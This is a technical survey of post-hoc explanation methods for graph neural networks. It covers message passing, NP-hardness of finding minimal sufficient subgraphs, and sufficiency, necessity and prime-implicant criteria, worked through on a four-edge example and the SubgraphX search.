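# Simplifying assumptions in post-hoc explanations of graph neural networks: what they make computable and what they hide

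## What a graph neural network computes and why explaining it is a large search

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. On a social platform, the nodes are users and the edges are their interactions. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it, such as a code for an atom's chemical element. Graphs can represent many kinds of data, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) lists uses of GNNs that include sorting scientific papers by their citations, finding antibacterial molecules and forecasting the weather.

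A trained GNN outputs a label or a number. For a molecule, that output doesn't show which atoms and bonds were responsible for it. Post-hoc explanation leaves the trained network unchanged and uses a separate procedure, the explainer, which takes the network and one of its predictions and tries to identify the parts of the input responsible for that prediction. If the network has classed a molecule as mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations), the explainer might return a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms attached. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses this NO₂ group as its opening illustration.

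### One round of message passing

Most GNNs compute in rounds, also known as layers, that update a vector for each node. Each vector starts as the node's features. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each round into three steps. In the message step, the network computes a vector, called a message, for every edge from the current vectors of the two nodes it connects, and from the edge's type if there are several types. In the aggregate step, the network merges all the messages that arrive at a node into one vector. In the update step, a small neural network combines this merged vector with the node's vector from the previous round to produce the node's new vector.

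The network applies the same functions at every node, so once trained it can run on graphs of any size. A graph doesn't order a node's neighbours, so the aggregate doesn't depend on their order either. After one round a node's vector reflects its immediate neighbours, and after k rounds it reflects everything up to k edges away. A last step turns vectors into a prediction. A prediction about one node needs only that node's final vector, while for a prediction about the whole graph the network first pools the vectors of all nodes, often by adding them up.

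### How GIN, GCN and GAT weigh the messages

The common GNNs differ mainly in how much each message counts. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, uses a plain sum. Written out as in *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026), the new vector of node v is

h(v) ← MLP( (1 + γ) · h(v) + Σ h(u) )

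The sum runs over the neighbours u of v and counts each one in full. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary small neural network, and γ is a coefficient that sets how much the node's own vector counts. Summing keeps information that averaging loses. For example, a node with one neighbour of value 1 and a node with two such neighbours have the same average, 1, but their sums are 1 and 2. Xu and colleagues proved that if the possible features are countable and neighbourhoods have bounded size, some encoding of the neighbours gives any two different collections of neighbours different sums.

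In a graph convolutional network (GCN) the weight of a message depends on how many edges its two endpoints have. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, give the rule in matrix form. For a single node it comes to

h(v) ← δ( Σ Θ h(u) / √( d(u) · d(v) ) )

Here the sum includes v itself, d is a node's degree (its number of edges) plus one, Θ is a matrix of learned weights and δ is a simple nonlinear function. If a node has four neighbours that have no other edges, its own d is 5 and each neighbour's is 2, so every neighbour's message has weight 1/√10, about 0.32. Deleting one of the four edges lowers the node's d to 4. The weight of each remaining message then rises by 12 per cent to 1/√8, about 0.35, even though its own edge is unchanged.

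A graph attention network (GAT) computes its weights from the contents of the nodes. In the original design, which Veličković and colleagues (2017) set out in *Graph Attention Networks*, a learned function gives each neighbour u of v a score e(v,u), and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(v,u) = exp e(v,u) / Σ exp e(v,k), summed over all neighbours k

Suppose a node and its four neighbours all get equal scores, with the node counted as its own neighbour, as is usual. Each has weight 0.2, and if one neighbour is removed, the weight of each of the others rises to 0.25. *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) writes the GCN and the GAT as the same weighted sum over neighbours, with different rules for the weights. This weighting matters to an explainer because dropping an edge in a GCN or a GAT also reweights everything else that arrives at the node,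 whereas in a single GIN round it only removes one term from a sum.

### What an explainer returns

An explainer usually returns an explanation subgraph, the set of nodes or edges it picks out. This can be written as a mask with one number for each edge. A hard mask keeps an edge (1) or drops it (0), so it describes an actual subgraph. A soft mask gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. In a plain-sum network, a weight of 0.6 can mean that the edge's message arrives at 60 per cent of its strength. No subgraph corresponds to that, so the weights have to be rounded to get one.

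*GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explainers, gives a common definition of the explanation task, which is to find the smallest subgraph on which the network makes the same prediction as on the full graph. An explanation that preserves the prediction is called sufficient. Without the size requirement, the full graph would always qualify as a best explanation, because it preserves its own prediction.

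"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning, and the hardness results below depend on which meaning is used. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation sufficient only if every graph that contains it gets the same label, including graphs larger than the given one. It uses "deletion sufficiency" for the weaker condition, which is tested only by removing parts of the given graph. People mostly use the weaker condition in practice, often in its simplest form, where they run the network on the explanation alone and compare the result with the original label.

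### Counting the candidates

An explainer can usually ignore most of a large graph. When the prediction concerns one node and the network has L rounds, only messages from within L edges of that node can arrive in time. Ying and colleagues call the nodes and edges whose messages can reach the output the computation graph, and search for explanations inside it. (In a GCN there is a small leak, since an edge just outside the computation graph can still change the degree of a node on its rim.)

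The computation graph can still be large. If every node has ten neighbours and no two of them share any, the computation graph has 10 edges for one round and 100 for two. For a prediction about a whole graph, such as the toxicity of a molecule, it is normally the entire input.

Each edge is either in the explanation or out of it, so a graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs. Luo and colleagues use this count to justify giving up on direct search, and Ying and colleagues make the same argument without the formula. Ten edges give 1,024 candidates, and 30 give about 1.07 billion. At a million network evaluations a second, trying them all would take about 18 minutes for 30 edges, 36 years for 50 edges, and 40 quadrillion years for the 100 edges of the two-round example. Brute force may be feasible for a single prediction on a small molecule, but not for thousands of predictions or for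 one on a moderately dense graph.

### What the hardness results prove

A problem with a huge number of candidates can still be easy if there is a way to find the answer without checking them all. Thirty playing cards, for example, have more than 10³² orderings, but anyone can sort them in a minute or two.

Very simple models can be explained without a large search. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied classifiers whose input is a fixed list of yes/no features, and asked whether some k of those features guarantee the prediction whatever values the others take. For a single perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, one can answer this quickly by ranking the features by importance for the given input and checking whether the top k suffice. This works because each feature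 contributes separately to the total.

The shortcut doesn't work for networks with hidden layers. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved a result very close to the GNN case for ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Under the definition used here, a subset of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other feature is set to a fixed baseline value. Deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most k features exists is NP-complete. Any proposed subset is easy to check, but an efficient method for finding one in all cases would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but this is unproved.

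The proof starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the n variables of a logical formula φ makes φ true. If setting all variables to true works, the question is settled, so we can assume it does not. We then build a ReLU network that computes the formula "φ, or all n variables are true", with all ones as the input and all zeros as the baseline. The network outputs 1 on the full input because the added clause is true. Zeroing one or more features makes that clause false, so the output stays at 1 exactly when the resulting assignment makes φ true. A sufficient subset smaller than the whole input therefore exists exactly when φ has a solution.

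A hard mask over edges also uses ones for what is kept and zeros for what is removed, so the argument extends to graphs. Suppose a target node has n neighbours, and neighbour i has a feature vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If the target aggregates by plain sum, it receives a vector with a 1 for each remaining edge and a 0 for each removed one. Let the update network be the one that Bassan and colleagues construct. Choosing edges is then the same as choosing an assignment, so finding the smallest sufficient edge set is NP-hard for a GNN with a single round of message passing. Because the proof uses the bound k = n − 1, even deciding whether any edge can be removed is hard.

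Finding a nearly smallest subset is also hard in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to get within a certain factor of the minimum size. For the fixed-baseline case, they give this factor as n^(1−ε) in the main text and n^(1/2−ε) in the appendix, for any ε above zero. Even the weaker result rules out a useful guarantee, since with 10,000 features the factor is close to 100 when ε is small.

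The stricter notion of sufficiency, which lets the remaining features take any value, is even harder to compute. For multilayer perceptrons, Barceló and colleagues found that checking one candidate is co-NP-complete and that finding a smallest one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class widely believed to be larger than NP. Bassan and colleagues extended the Σ₂ᵖ result from binary to continuous inputs. Fixing a baseline therefore saves a lot of computation, because checking a candidate takes one run of the network instead of a search over every value the remaining features could take.

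Two papers from the database community treat GNNs directly, and both confirm that a single check takes little computation. Qiu and colleagues prove that one can verify in polynomial time whether a subgraph preserves the prediction and whether removing its edges changes the prediction. The check takes a few runs of the network, and for typical GNNs the time per run grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. They also prove that it is NP-hard to verify whether an explanation survives any change to up to k node pairs elsewhere in the graph. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliceGX*, study how to find connected explanations that contain the target node and have at most k explanatory nodes. They show that this is NP-hard by reduction from maximum coverage (choose k sets that together cover at least b items). The paper only sketches the proof, assuming a two-layer GNN trained to label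 the target correctly without writing out its weights. Its problem also differs slightly from the one above, in that it counts nodes instead of edges, requires connectedness, and accepts a subgraph that either preserves the prediction or changes it when removed.

Other hardness theorems for GNN explanation concern different problems, so citing them for this one would be a mistake. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) proves that finding the fewest added edges that flip a node's label is NP-hard. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) deals with summaries of many explanations. Verifying such a summary is hard even for a fixed GNN, because it involves testing whether one graph occurs inside another.

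All of these are worst-case results. The network in the satisfiability proof encodes a logic puzzle, and none of these theorems implies that a GNN trained on molecules is nearly as hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues note that the limits do not apply directly to the running time of heuristic methods. The results also allow k to grow with the input. If k stays small, trying every subset of that size is feasible. For example, 30 edges have only 4,060 subsets of three. Unless P equals NP, the theorems do rule out a fast general method that always returns the smallest sufficient subgraph. An explainer that is fast on every input must therefore rely on a further assumption or sometimes miss that subgraph.

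### A four-edge example

A model with only four edges is small enough to search completely, which makes it possible to compare any explainer's answer with the truth. A target node has two neighbours of type A, joined to it by edges a and b, and two neighbours of type C, joined to it by edges c and d. Write m for the number of A edges kept and n for the number of C edges kept. The model's score is

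score = ReLU(m − 1) + n − ReLU(n − 1)

The first term is 0 when m is 0 or 1, and 1 when m is 2, so both A edges are needed for that point. The other two terms together give 0 when n is 0 and 1 when n is 1 or 2, so either C edge is enough for the other point and the second one adds nothing.

This is a GNN with one round of message passing. Each A neighbour sends the message (1, 0) and each C neighbour sends (0, 1). The target node takes a plain sum of these messages, as in a GIN, to get (m, n), and an update network with three ReLU units turns that into the score. Because the sum is plain, removing one edge doesn't change the messages along the others.

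Four edges give 2⁴ = 16 subgraphs. The rows of the table show which A edges remain and the columns which C edges remain.

| A edges kept | no C edge | c | d | c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The full graph scores 2. Only two smaller subgraphs also score 2, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, and both have three edges, so even this example has no unique smallest sufficient explanation. Such ties are not unusual. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) study a related kind of minimal explanation for graph classifiers, which must still hold no matter how much of the rest of the graph is added back, and note that a single prediction can have several.

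On larger graphs nobody can fill in such a table, and explainers simplify the search instead. In the order in which they arise, the simplifications are:

1. settling on one thing that the explanation must show;
2. limiting which subgraphs count as candidates;
3. fixing what replaces a removed node, edge or feature;
4. treating edges as independent of one another;
5. letting edges be fractional, and rounding them at the end;
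6. scoring edges one at a time.

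## Choosing what the explanation must show

An explainer needs a test for deciding which edges are "responsible" for a prediction, and three are common. Edges are sufficient, as before, if keeping only them preserves the output. They are necessary if altering them, usually by deletion, changes the output. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the graph that flips the predicted label, or, as *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) defines it, the closest graph to which the network gives a different label. Most explainers use only one of these tests, which reduces computation, but the tests can select different edges even in a graph with only four.

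### Three tests on the four-edge example

A search for a smallest sufficient subgraph returns either {a, b, c} or {a, b, d}. If it returns {a, b, c}, the answer does not show that d could have replaced c.

Deleting one edge at a time gives a different result. Deleting a or b alone lowers the score from 2 to 1, while deleting c or d alone leaves it at 2 because the other is still there. Anyone who reads these changes as importance scores will conclude that the C neighbours are irrelevant. Yet deleting c and d together lowers the score by 1, as much as deleting a. Testing pairs would reveal this, but on a graph with 100 edges it takes 4,950 deletions instead of 100, and it would still miss a group of three interchangeable edges.

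A counterfactual needs a label to flip, so suppose the model's prediction is positive when the score reaches some cutoff. The answers then depend heavily on the cutoff:

| Test on the full graph | Positive from 1.5 | Positive from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sets that keep the label | {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} | {c}, {d} |
| Single edges whose deletion flips the label | a, b | none |
| Smallest deletions that flip the label | {a}, {b} | {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} |

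With the lower cutoff, every edge looks irrelevant when edges are deleted one at a time, because either C edge alone or the two A edges together are enough to keep the label. The score is the same in both columns, so an explainer has to specify both the output it explains and the test it applies.

Counterfactuals can also add edges. With the higher cutoff, a graph that has only a and c is negative, and no deletion makes it positive, but adding b does. Explainers that only delete edges cannot find that change. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) removes this restriction.

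### From mutual information to cross-entropy

GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced, tests for sufficiency, although its starting formula doesn't make this obvious. Leaving node features aside, it looks for the subgraph S that maximises

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S)

Y is the predicted label, treated as a random variable, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term doesn't depend on S because the network is already trained. Dropping it changes nothing about which subgraph wins, so maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising the second term. If p(c) is the probability that the network gives to class c when it runs on S alone, that term is

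H(Y | G = S) = − Σ p(c) log p(c)

Mutual information normally averages over many possible inputs. This formula concerns a single subgraph, and it measures only how certain the network is there.

Entropy measures how concentrated the predicted probabilities are, regardless of which class is most probable. Suppose the network gives a molecule a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic. On one subgraph the probability is 0.8, and on another it is 0.01. The entropies (in natural logarithms) are 0.50 and 0.06, so minimising entropy selects the second subgraph, even though the network gives the opposite label a probability of 0.99 there. Ying and colleagues write that minimising the entropy in effect maximises the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, that is true only among subgraphs on which that class still has a probability above 0.5.

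The version that they actually optimise replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy between the predicted class ŷ and the output on the subgraph:

loss = − log p(ŷ)

The two subgraphs now have losses of 0.22 and 4.61, so the search selects the first. Ying and colleagues present this version of the objective as computationally efficient and meant for users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class. It is also a better statement of the question. If the true label replaces ŷ and the model was wrong, the search instead looks for parts of the graph that would have led to the right answer.

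The cross-entropy ignores the network's original confidence in the class and how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If the full graph gets a probability of 0.55 for the class, a subgraph that gets 0.99 scores better than one that reproduces the 0.55. The explanation therefore shows the strongest evidence for the class and can leave out whatever lowered the network's confidence.

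None of these formulas favours small subgraphs, so GNNExplainer adds a size limit or a penalty on the total edge weight. The formulas also don't involve running the network on the graph without the explanation. Ying and colleagues describe a node as a good counterfactual explanation if removing it sharply lowers the predicted probability, but the loss contains no term for this. In the four-edge example, if the limit is three edges and the probability rises with the score, the best hard mask is {a, b, c} or {a, b, d}.

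### Explanations that only signal the label

Keeping the model's own output in the objective turns out to matter for another reason, which Huang, Shirani and Luo set out in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2024). They study the graph information bottleneck, a principle that several papers use to describe what explainers do. It considers a whole population of graphs and looks for the explainer that minimises

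I(G, G′) + α H(Y | G′)

subject to a limit on the expected number of edges. G is a random input graph, G′ its explanation, Y the label and α a positive weight. The first term, the mutual information between graph and explanation, penalises explanations that reveal a lot about the graph. The second penalises explanations from which the label is hard to predict.

For example, suppose half of all molecules are mutagenic, half of those because of an NO₂ group and the rest because of an NH₂ group. A sensible explainer returns the group that is present, or nothing if the molecule is harmless. If we ignore the group's position, this output carries 1.5 bits of information about the molecule and determines the label. Now suppose every molecule also contains a carbon–carbon bond, and another explainer returns one such bond for each mutagenic molecule and nothing for the others. Its output also determines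 the label but carries only 1 bit, so it scores better for any value of α, even though the bond has nothing to do with mutagenicity and only encodes the label.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version for every task in which some function h(G) captures all the graph's information about the label, including every task where the graph fully determines the label. They show that, for any α, some optimal explainer depends on the graph only through h(G).

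The proof starts with any optimal explainer, whose output we can call G*, and builds a second one. Given a graph, the second explainer computes h(G), draws at random another graph with the same value of h, and returns the first explainer's output for that other graph. The label is exactly as predictable as before, because the new explanation has the same statistical relation to h(G) as the old one and the label depends on the graph only through h(G). The new explanation can't reveal more about the input either:

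I(G′, G) ≤ I(G′, h(G)) = I(G*, h(G)) ≤ I(G*, G)

The first inequality holds because the second explainer uses nothing from the graph except h(G). The equality holds because the two explanations relate to h(G) in the same way. The last inequality holds because h(G) is computed from G. So the second explainer is optimal too. When h(G) is the label, a user who has the prediction learns nothing more from the second explainer's output.

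The proof of this theorem doesn't carry over directly to actual explainers that must return a part of the input. The redrawn explanation comes from a different graph, so it may contain edges that the input lacks, and the objective as Huang and colleagues write it allows this. The problem still arises for these explainers, since the carbon–carbon bond in the example is a real part of each molecule.

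Their remedy is to replace H(Y | G′) with the cross-entropy between the label and f(G′), where f is the network under explanation. H(Y | G′) measures how well the best possible predictor could guess the label from G′, even if that predictor relied on the code. The trained network has not learned the code, so given a lone carbon–carbon bond it will presumably not predict "mutagenic", and the cross-entropy will be high. Huang and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer (Luo and colleagues' method) already used this form, but justified it as an easily computed approximation to the information bottleneck.

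*Hide&Seek* (2026) discusses the same failure outside graphs, in systems that train a selector of input features together with a predictor that sees only the selected features. Jethani and colleagues had shown in 2021 that such a selector can encode the class in its choice of features, for instance by always selecting the third feature for the third class. The predictor learns the code during training. A post-hoc explainer can't train its network to use such a code, because the network is fixed, but it can still exploit whatever the network outputs on odd fragments. For example, if the network labels an empty graph "mutagenic", an empty explanation of a "mutagenic" prediction has a low cross-entropy.

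### Preserving the prediction and prime implicants

A network may give a subgraph the same label as the full graph but change that label when parts of the rest of the graph are added back. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* distinguishes trivial explanations from prime-implicant explanations. A trivial explanation is a smallest subgraph that receives the same label as the full graph. A prime-implicant explanation is a subgraph that keeps the label no matter how much of the rest of the graph is added back, and no smaller part of it has this property.

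The paper's example uses two rules for classifying graphs: "there is at least one edge" and "no node is isolated". A triangle satisfies both, and so does any one of its edges taken with its two endpoints, so that edge is a trivial explanation under either rule. The two rules have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so no collection of these explanations could show which rule a network had learned. The prime implicants do differ. One edge of the triangle is enough under the first rule, but the second requires two, because adding the third node without either of its edges to a single-edge explanation would flip the label.

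In the four-edge example with the cutoff at 0.5, the trivial explanations are {c} and {d}. The prime implicants are {c}, {d} and {a, b}, because a prime implicant must have no superfluous edges but need not be the smallest one available. Only the prime implicants show that the A edges together are also enough to produce the same label.

Trivial explanations and prime implicants overlap where the label depends on the presence of a pattern. The paper proves that, for any rule of the form "some nodes exist that satisfy this condition", a trivial explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. The proof uses subgraphs that keep every edge between the chosen nodes. If the explainer can delete individual edges, the result holds only when the condition does not require an edge to be absent, because restoring that edge could destroy the pattern. The theorems concern networks with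 a built-in explanation step, but according to the paper they should also apply to many post-hoc explainers, which likewise look for the smallest subgraph that explains the prediction.

Verifying a prime implicant takes far more computation than checking the label of a trivial explanation, which takes a single run. Checking that five of 30 edges keep the label whichever of the other 25 are added back can take 2²⁵ runs, about 34 million. Prime implicants can still be computed for small graphs, and Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction* for a GNN that predicts whether a chemical reaction can take place. They started from the whole reaction graph, removed parts step by step, and abandoned a branch as soon as the label changed. Experts rated 179 of the resulting explanations, which consistently contained the atoms and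 bonds that matter chemically, but often others as well. The network's label on some partial reaction may depend on an atom that a chemist considers redundant.

A prime implicant can also be empty. With the cutoff at 1.5, the graph with only a and c is negative, as are all its subgraphs, so the empty set preserves the label whichever parts of the graph one adds back. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer and colleagues show that this happens with any class that a graph always stays in when it loses parts. For example, if a classifier recognises graphs without cycles, a single node passes as an explanation.

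The guarantee also applies only to the given graph. The same paper found that 25 of the 183 molecules in MUTAG, a standard dataset of compounds labelled for mutagenicity, are subgraphs of another molecule in the dataset with the opposite label. Neither such a molecule nor any part of it can guarantee its label in every larger molecule containing it. This follows from the labels, so it applies to any network that classifies those molecules correctly.

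### Asking for sufficiency and necessity together

Prime implicants also determine when an explanation has any necessity. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that deleting edges from an explanation can change the label only if the explanation shares an edge with every prime implicant of the prediction. Otherwise, some prime implicant survives the deletion and the label stays the same. With the cutoff at 1.5, the prime implicants are {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}. The set {c} shares no edge with the second, so deleting c cannot change the label, while {c, d} shares an edge with both, so deleting c and d can. A sufficient explanation can therefore have zero necessity, as a single edge of the triangle does under the rule "there is at least one edge".

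Some explainers combine both requirements in one objective. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use a quantity from the theory of causality: the probability that the network would predict ŷ if the explanation held and would not predict ŷ if it didn't. This joint probability is hard to compute, because it concerns what would happen in two incompatible situations at once. Cai and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead:

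max{ 0, P(not ŷ without the explanation) + P(ŷ with the explanation) − 1 }

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, both conditions must hold together at least 70 per cent of the time. The bound is exact under monotonicity, which means that the explanation never prevents a prediction that its absence would produce.

"Without the explanation" here means any other choice of edges. For {a, b, c} with the cutoff at 1.5, we can draw the alternative uniformly from the other 15 subgraphs. Keeping exactly {a, b, c} always gives a positive label, and 13 of the 15 alternatives are negative, so the bound is 13/15, or about 0.87. The bound is the same for {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d}. With alternatives drawn this way, it does not favor three edges over four, so the explainer still needs a separate preference for small explanations.

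CF², an earlier explainer, weighs sufficiency against necessity with adjustable parameters. Cai and colleagues object that this trade-off is heuristic, but their own method also makes one. Wherever the bound is above zero, maximising it means maximising the sum of the two probabilities, which gives them equal weight. Their method has the advantage of deriving these weights from a definition, so nobody has to tune them.

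### Perfect faithfulness in injective networks

Requiring both properties in full avoids a trade-off between them, but it can leave the whole graph as the only explanation. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. The paper proves that for an injective GNN, one that gives different outputs for different inputs, such an explanation is always the entire computation graph, which for a graph prediction is the whole graph.

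If the explanation leaves out any part of the computation graph, then by injectivity deleting that part changes the output, so the explanation wasn't sufficient. The full computation graph does pass, since nothing outside it affects the output and every deletion inside it changes the output. But one can draw the computation graph without knowing any of the network's learned weights, so returning it gives no information about what the network learned.

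The theorem assumes two classes, changes that only remove parts, and, for node predictions, messages that travel only between neighbours. If additions are allowed, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist. The measure of change must compare probabilities, because a deletion can shift the probability without changing the label, so the theorem doesn't apply to explainers that use only the label. It also doesn't cover networks that select a subgraph and then predict from it alone. These can have small, strictly faithful explanations in principle, though Azzolin and colleagues found that popular designs let information from the rest of the graph leak through.

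A trained network may not be injective. A ReLU unit can erase differences, which is why the four-edge model gives {c} and {c, d} the same score. But the argument holds as long as every deletion shifts the output a little, which is probably common in practice. If the four-edge model added 0.001 to its score for every edge kept, the full graph would score 2.004 and {a, b, c} would score 2.003, and only the set of all four edges would be strictly sufficient.

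A post-hoc explainer therefore has to allow some change in the output, and Azzolin and colleagues recommend explanations that are "faithful enough" and smaller than the computation graph. The amount of change allowed partly determines the explanation. In the modified model, the smallest sufficient set has four edges if the score may not change, three if it may change by up to 0.01, and one if it may change by up to 1.1.

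## Choosing which subgraphs are allowed

Most explainers restrict which subgraphs they test. Some restrictions exclude only subgraphs that could never matter, but others can exclude the right answer.

### The computation graph and the size cap

For a prediction about one node, searching only the computation graph loses nothing (apart from the small degree effect in a GCN) and can rule out most edges. One experiment in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) uses random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes in which each node receives about four edges. With four rounds of message passing, the prediction for one node depends on roughly 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 of the 4,000 edges. That still leaves 2³⁴⁰ candidate subgraphs, too many to check one by one. For a prediction about a whole graph, the restriction usually doesn't reduce the search at all.

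Explainers therefore also cap the size of the explanation. With a cap of five edges, a graph of 30 edges has 174,437 candidates instead of 1.07 billion. A graph of 100 edges has about 79 million, which would take 79 seconds to search at a million network evaluations a second. Raising the cap to ten edges would lengthen that search to seven months.

If the cap is smaller than the smallest sufficient explanation, the search can only return an insufficient one. In the four-edge example, the highest score possible with a cap of two edges is 1, half the score of the full graph. Eight different sets reach that score, including {c} and {a, b}, which share no edges. A user can detect the problem by comparing the model's output on the explanation with its original output, and can then raise the cap until the explanation's output stops improving.

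The right cap is hard to know in advance. Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the known answer on their synthetic graphs and to ten on real ones, but someone explaining a new prediction has no known answer. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* adds that one cap doesn't suit graphs of very different sizes. Some methods use a fraction of the graph instead, but the user still has to choose the fraction. Counting edges also ignores how much information the nodes' features carry.

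### Whole nodes and shared feature masks

Some explainers choose nodes and keep every edge between them, which gives a node-induced subgraph. Compared with choosing edges, this reduces the number of candidates more when the graph has many edges per node. The synthetic benchmark BA-Shapes has 700 nodes and 2,055 edges (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*), so choosing nodes reduces the candidates from 2²⁰⁵⁵ to 2⁷⁰⁰. The average MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms and 20 bonds, so the number falls only from about a million to 260,000.

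In the four-edge example, choosing neighbours is equivalent to choosing edges because each edge leads to a different neighbour. In a graph with cycles, choosing nodes can hide which edges matter. Suppose one network detects six carbon atoms in a closed ring, and another detects six carbon atoms linked in a row. On a six-carbon ring, the smallest sufficient set contains six bonds for the first network and five for the second. A node-based explainer returns all six atoms and all six bonds in both cases, so it can't show whether closing the ring matters. Deleting single edges inside the explanation would reveal the difference.

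GNNExplainer simplifies node features in a similar way, by learning one feature mask and applying it at every node in the explanation. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 14 features per atom, the mask has 14 entries instead of 420. The mask therefore has to treat a feature as important at every node or at none. If a network predicts someone's favourite sport from that person's age and their friends' hobbies, a shared mask keeps age and hobbies for everybody, so the friends' ages seem to matter too. Masking a feature at one node at a time distinguishes the effect of the person's age from that of their friends' ages.

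### How SubgraphX searches connected subgraphs

Another common restriction is to allow only connected subgraphs, in which a path joins any two nodes. How many subgraphs this rules out depends on the graph's shape. A chain of 18 nodes has 262,143 non-empty sets of nodes, of which only 171 are connected. If the same 18 nodes form a star, with one centre and 17 neighbours, about half of the sets are connected.

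SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues introduced, combines this restriction with node-induced subgraphs and a size cap. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs that spends more effort on choices that have led to good results. For a classifier of whole graphs it works as follows:

1. Start from the whole input graph. (For a node prediction, start from the computation graph.)
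2. Consider removing each of up to 12 nodes, together with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, keep only the largest piece.
3. Score each resulting subgraph, and move to the one with the highest sum of its average past reward and an exploration bonus.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subgraph is small enough. Add the score of this final subgraph to the record of every choice that led to it.
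5. Run the whole pass 20 times and return the final subgraph with the highest score.

The bonus in step 3 is

λ · R · √(visits to all the options) / (1 + visits to this option)

R is the option's own score and λ is a constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10. The bonus shrinks as the search revisits an option, so early passes try different removals and later passes favour those that scored well.

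The score is an estimated Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the subgraph adds to the output, averaged over different sets of other nodes that may be present. The averaging matters when parts work together, as in the four-edge example, where edge a gives a score of 0 on its own but adds 1 whenever b is present. SubgraphX draws 100 random sets of nearby nodes and runs the network on each set with and without the subgraph. Scoring one subgraph therefore takes 200 runs, and comparing 12 removals takes 2,400.

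"Nearby" means within L edges for a network with L rounds, since messages travel no further. For graph predictions this is an approximation, because the network pools all the node vectors and processes the result, so distant parts can still affect each other's contribution.

Yuan and colleagues measured the cost on 50 molecules, averaging 25 atoms, from BBBP, a dataset about which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier. Fidelity in this table is the change in the prediction when the explanation is removed:

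| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX without sampling | over 10 hours | not available |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the elevenfold speedup over sampling from all nodes to their approximation. But the slower version drew 1,000 samples per score instead of 100, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The fidelity comparison also favours SubgraphX because its score is higher for subgraphs whose removal changes the output, whereas GNNExplainer looks for subgraphs that preserve the prediction on their own.

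The order of removal also affects speed and fidelity. In a separate test on BBBP molecules, trying the nodes with the fewest edges first took 107 seconds and reached a fidelity of 0.66, while starting with the nodes that have the most edges took 22 seconds and reached 0.61. Removing a well-connected node often splits the graph, so the search shrinks it quickly but discards more pieces without examining them.

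Later search methods reduce computation further by scoring edges first. EiG-Search, a recent example, ranks edges and then runs a simple linear search for a subgraph. He and colleagues show that in its usual setting an edge's score is just the change in output when that edge alone is deleted, so EiG-Search would give c and d in the four-edge example a score of 0.

### Evidence in separate places

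For a node prediction, requiring a connected explanation loses nothing if the test is to run the network on the explanation alone. A piece with no path to the target node can't send it a message, so dropping that piece leaves the output unchanged. Ying and colleagues note that GNNExplainer's explanations of node predictions therefore tend to be connected even without a rule requiring it.

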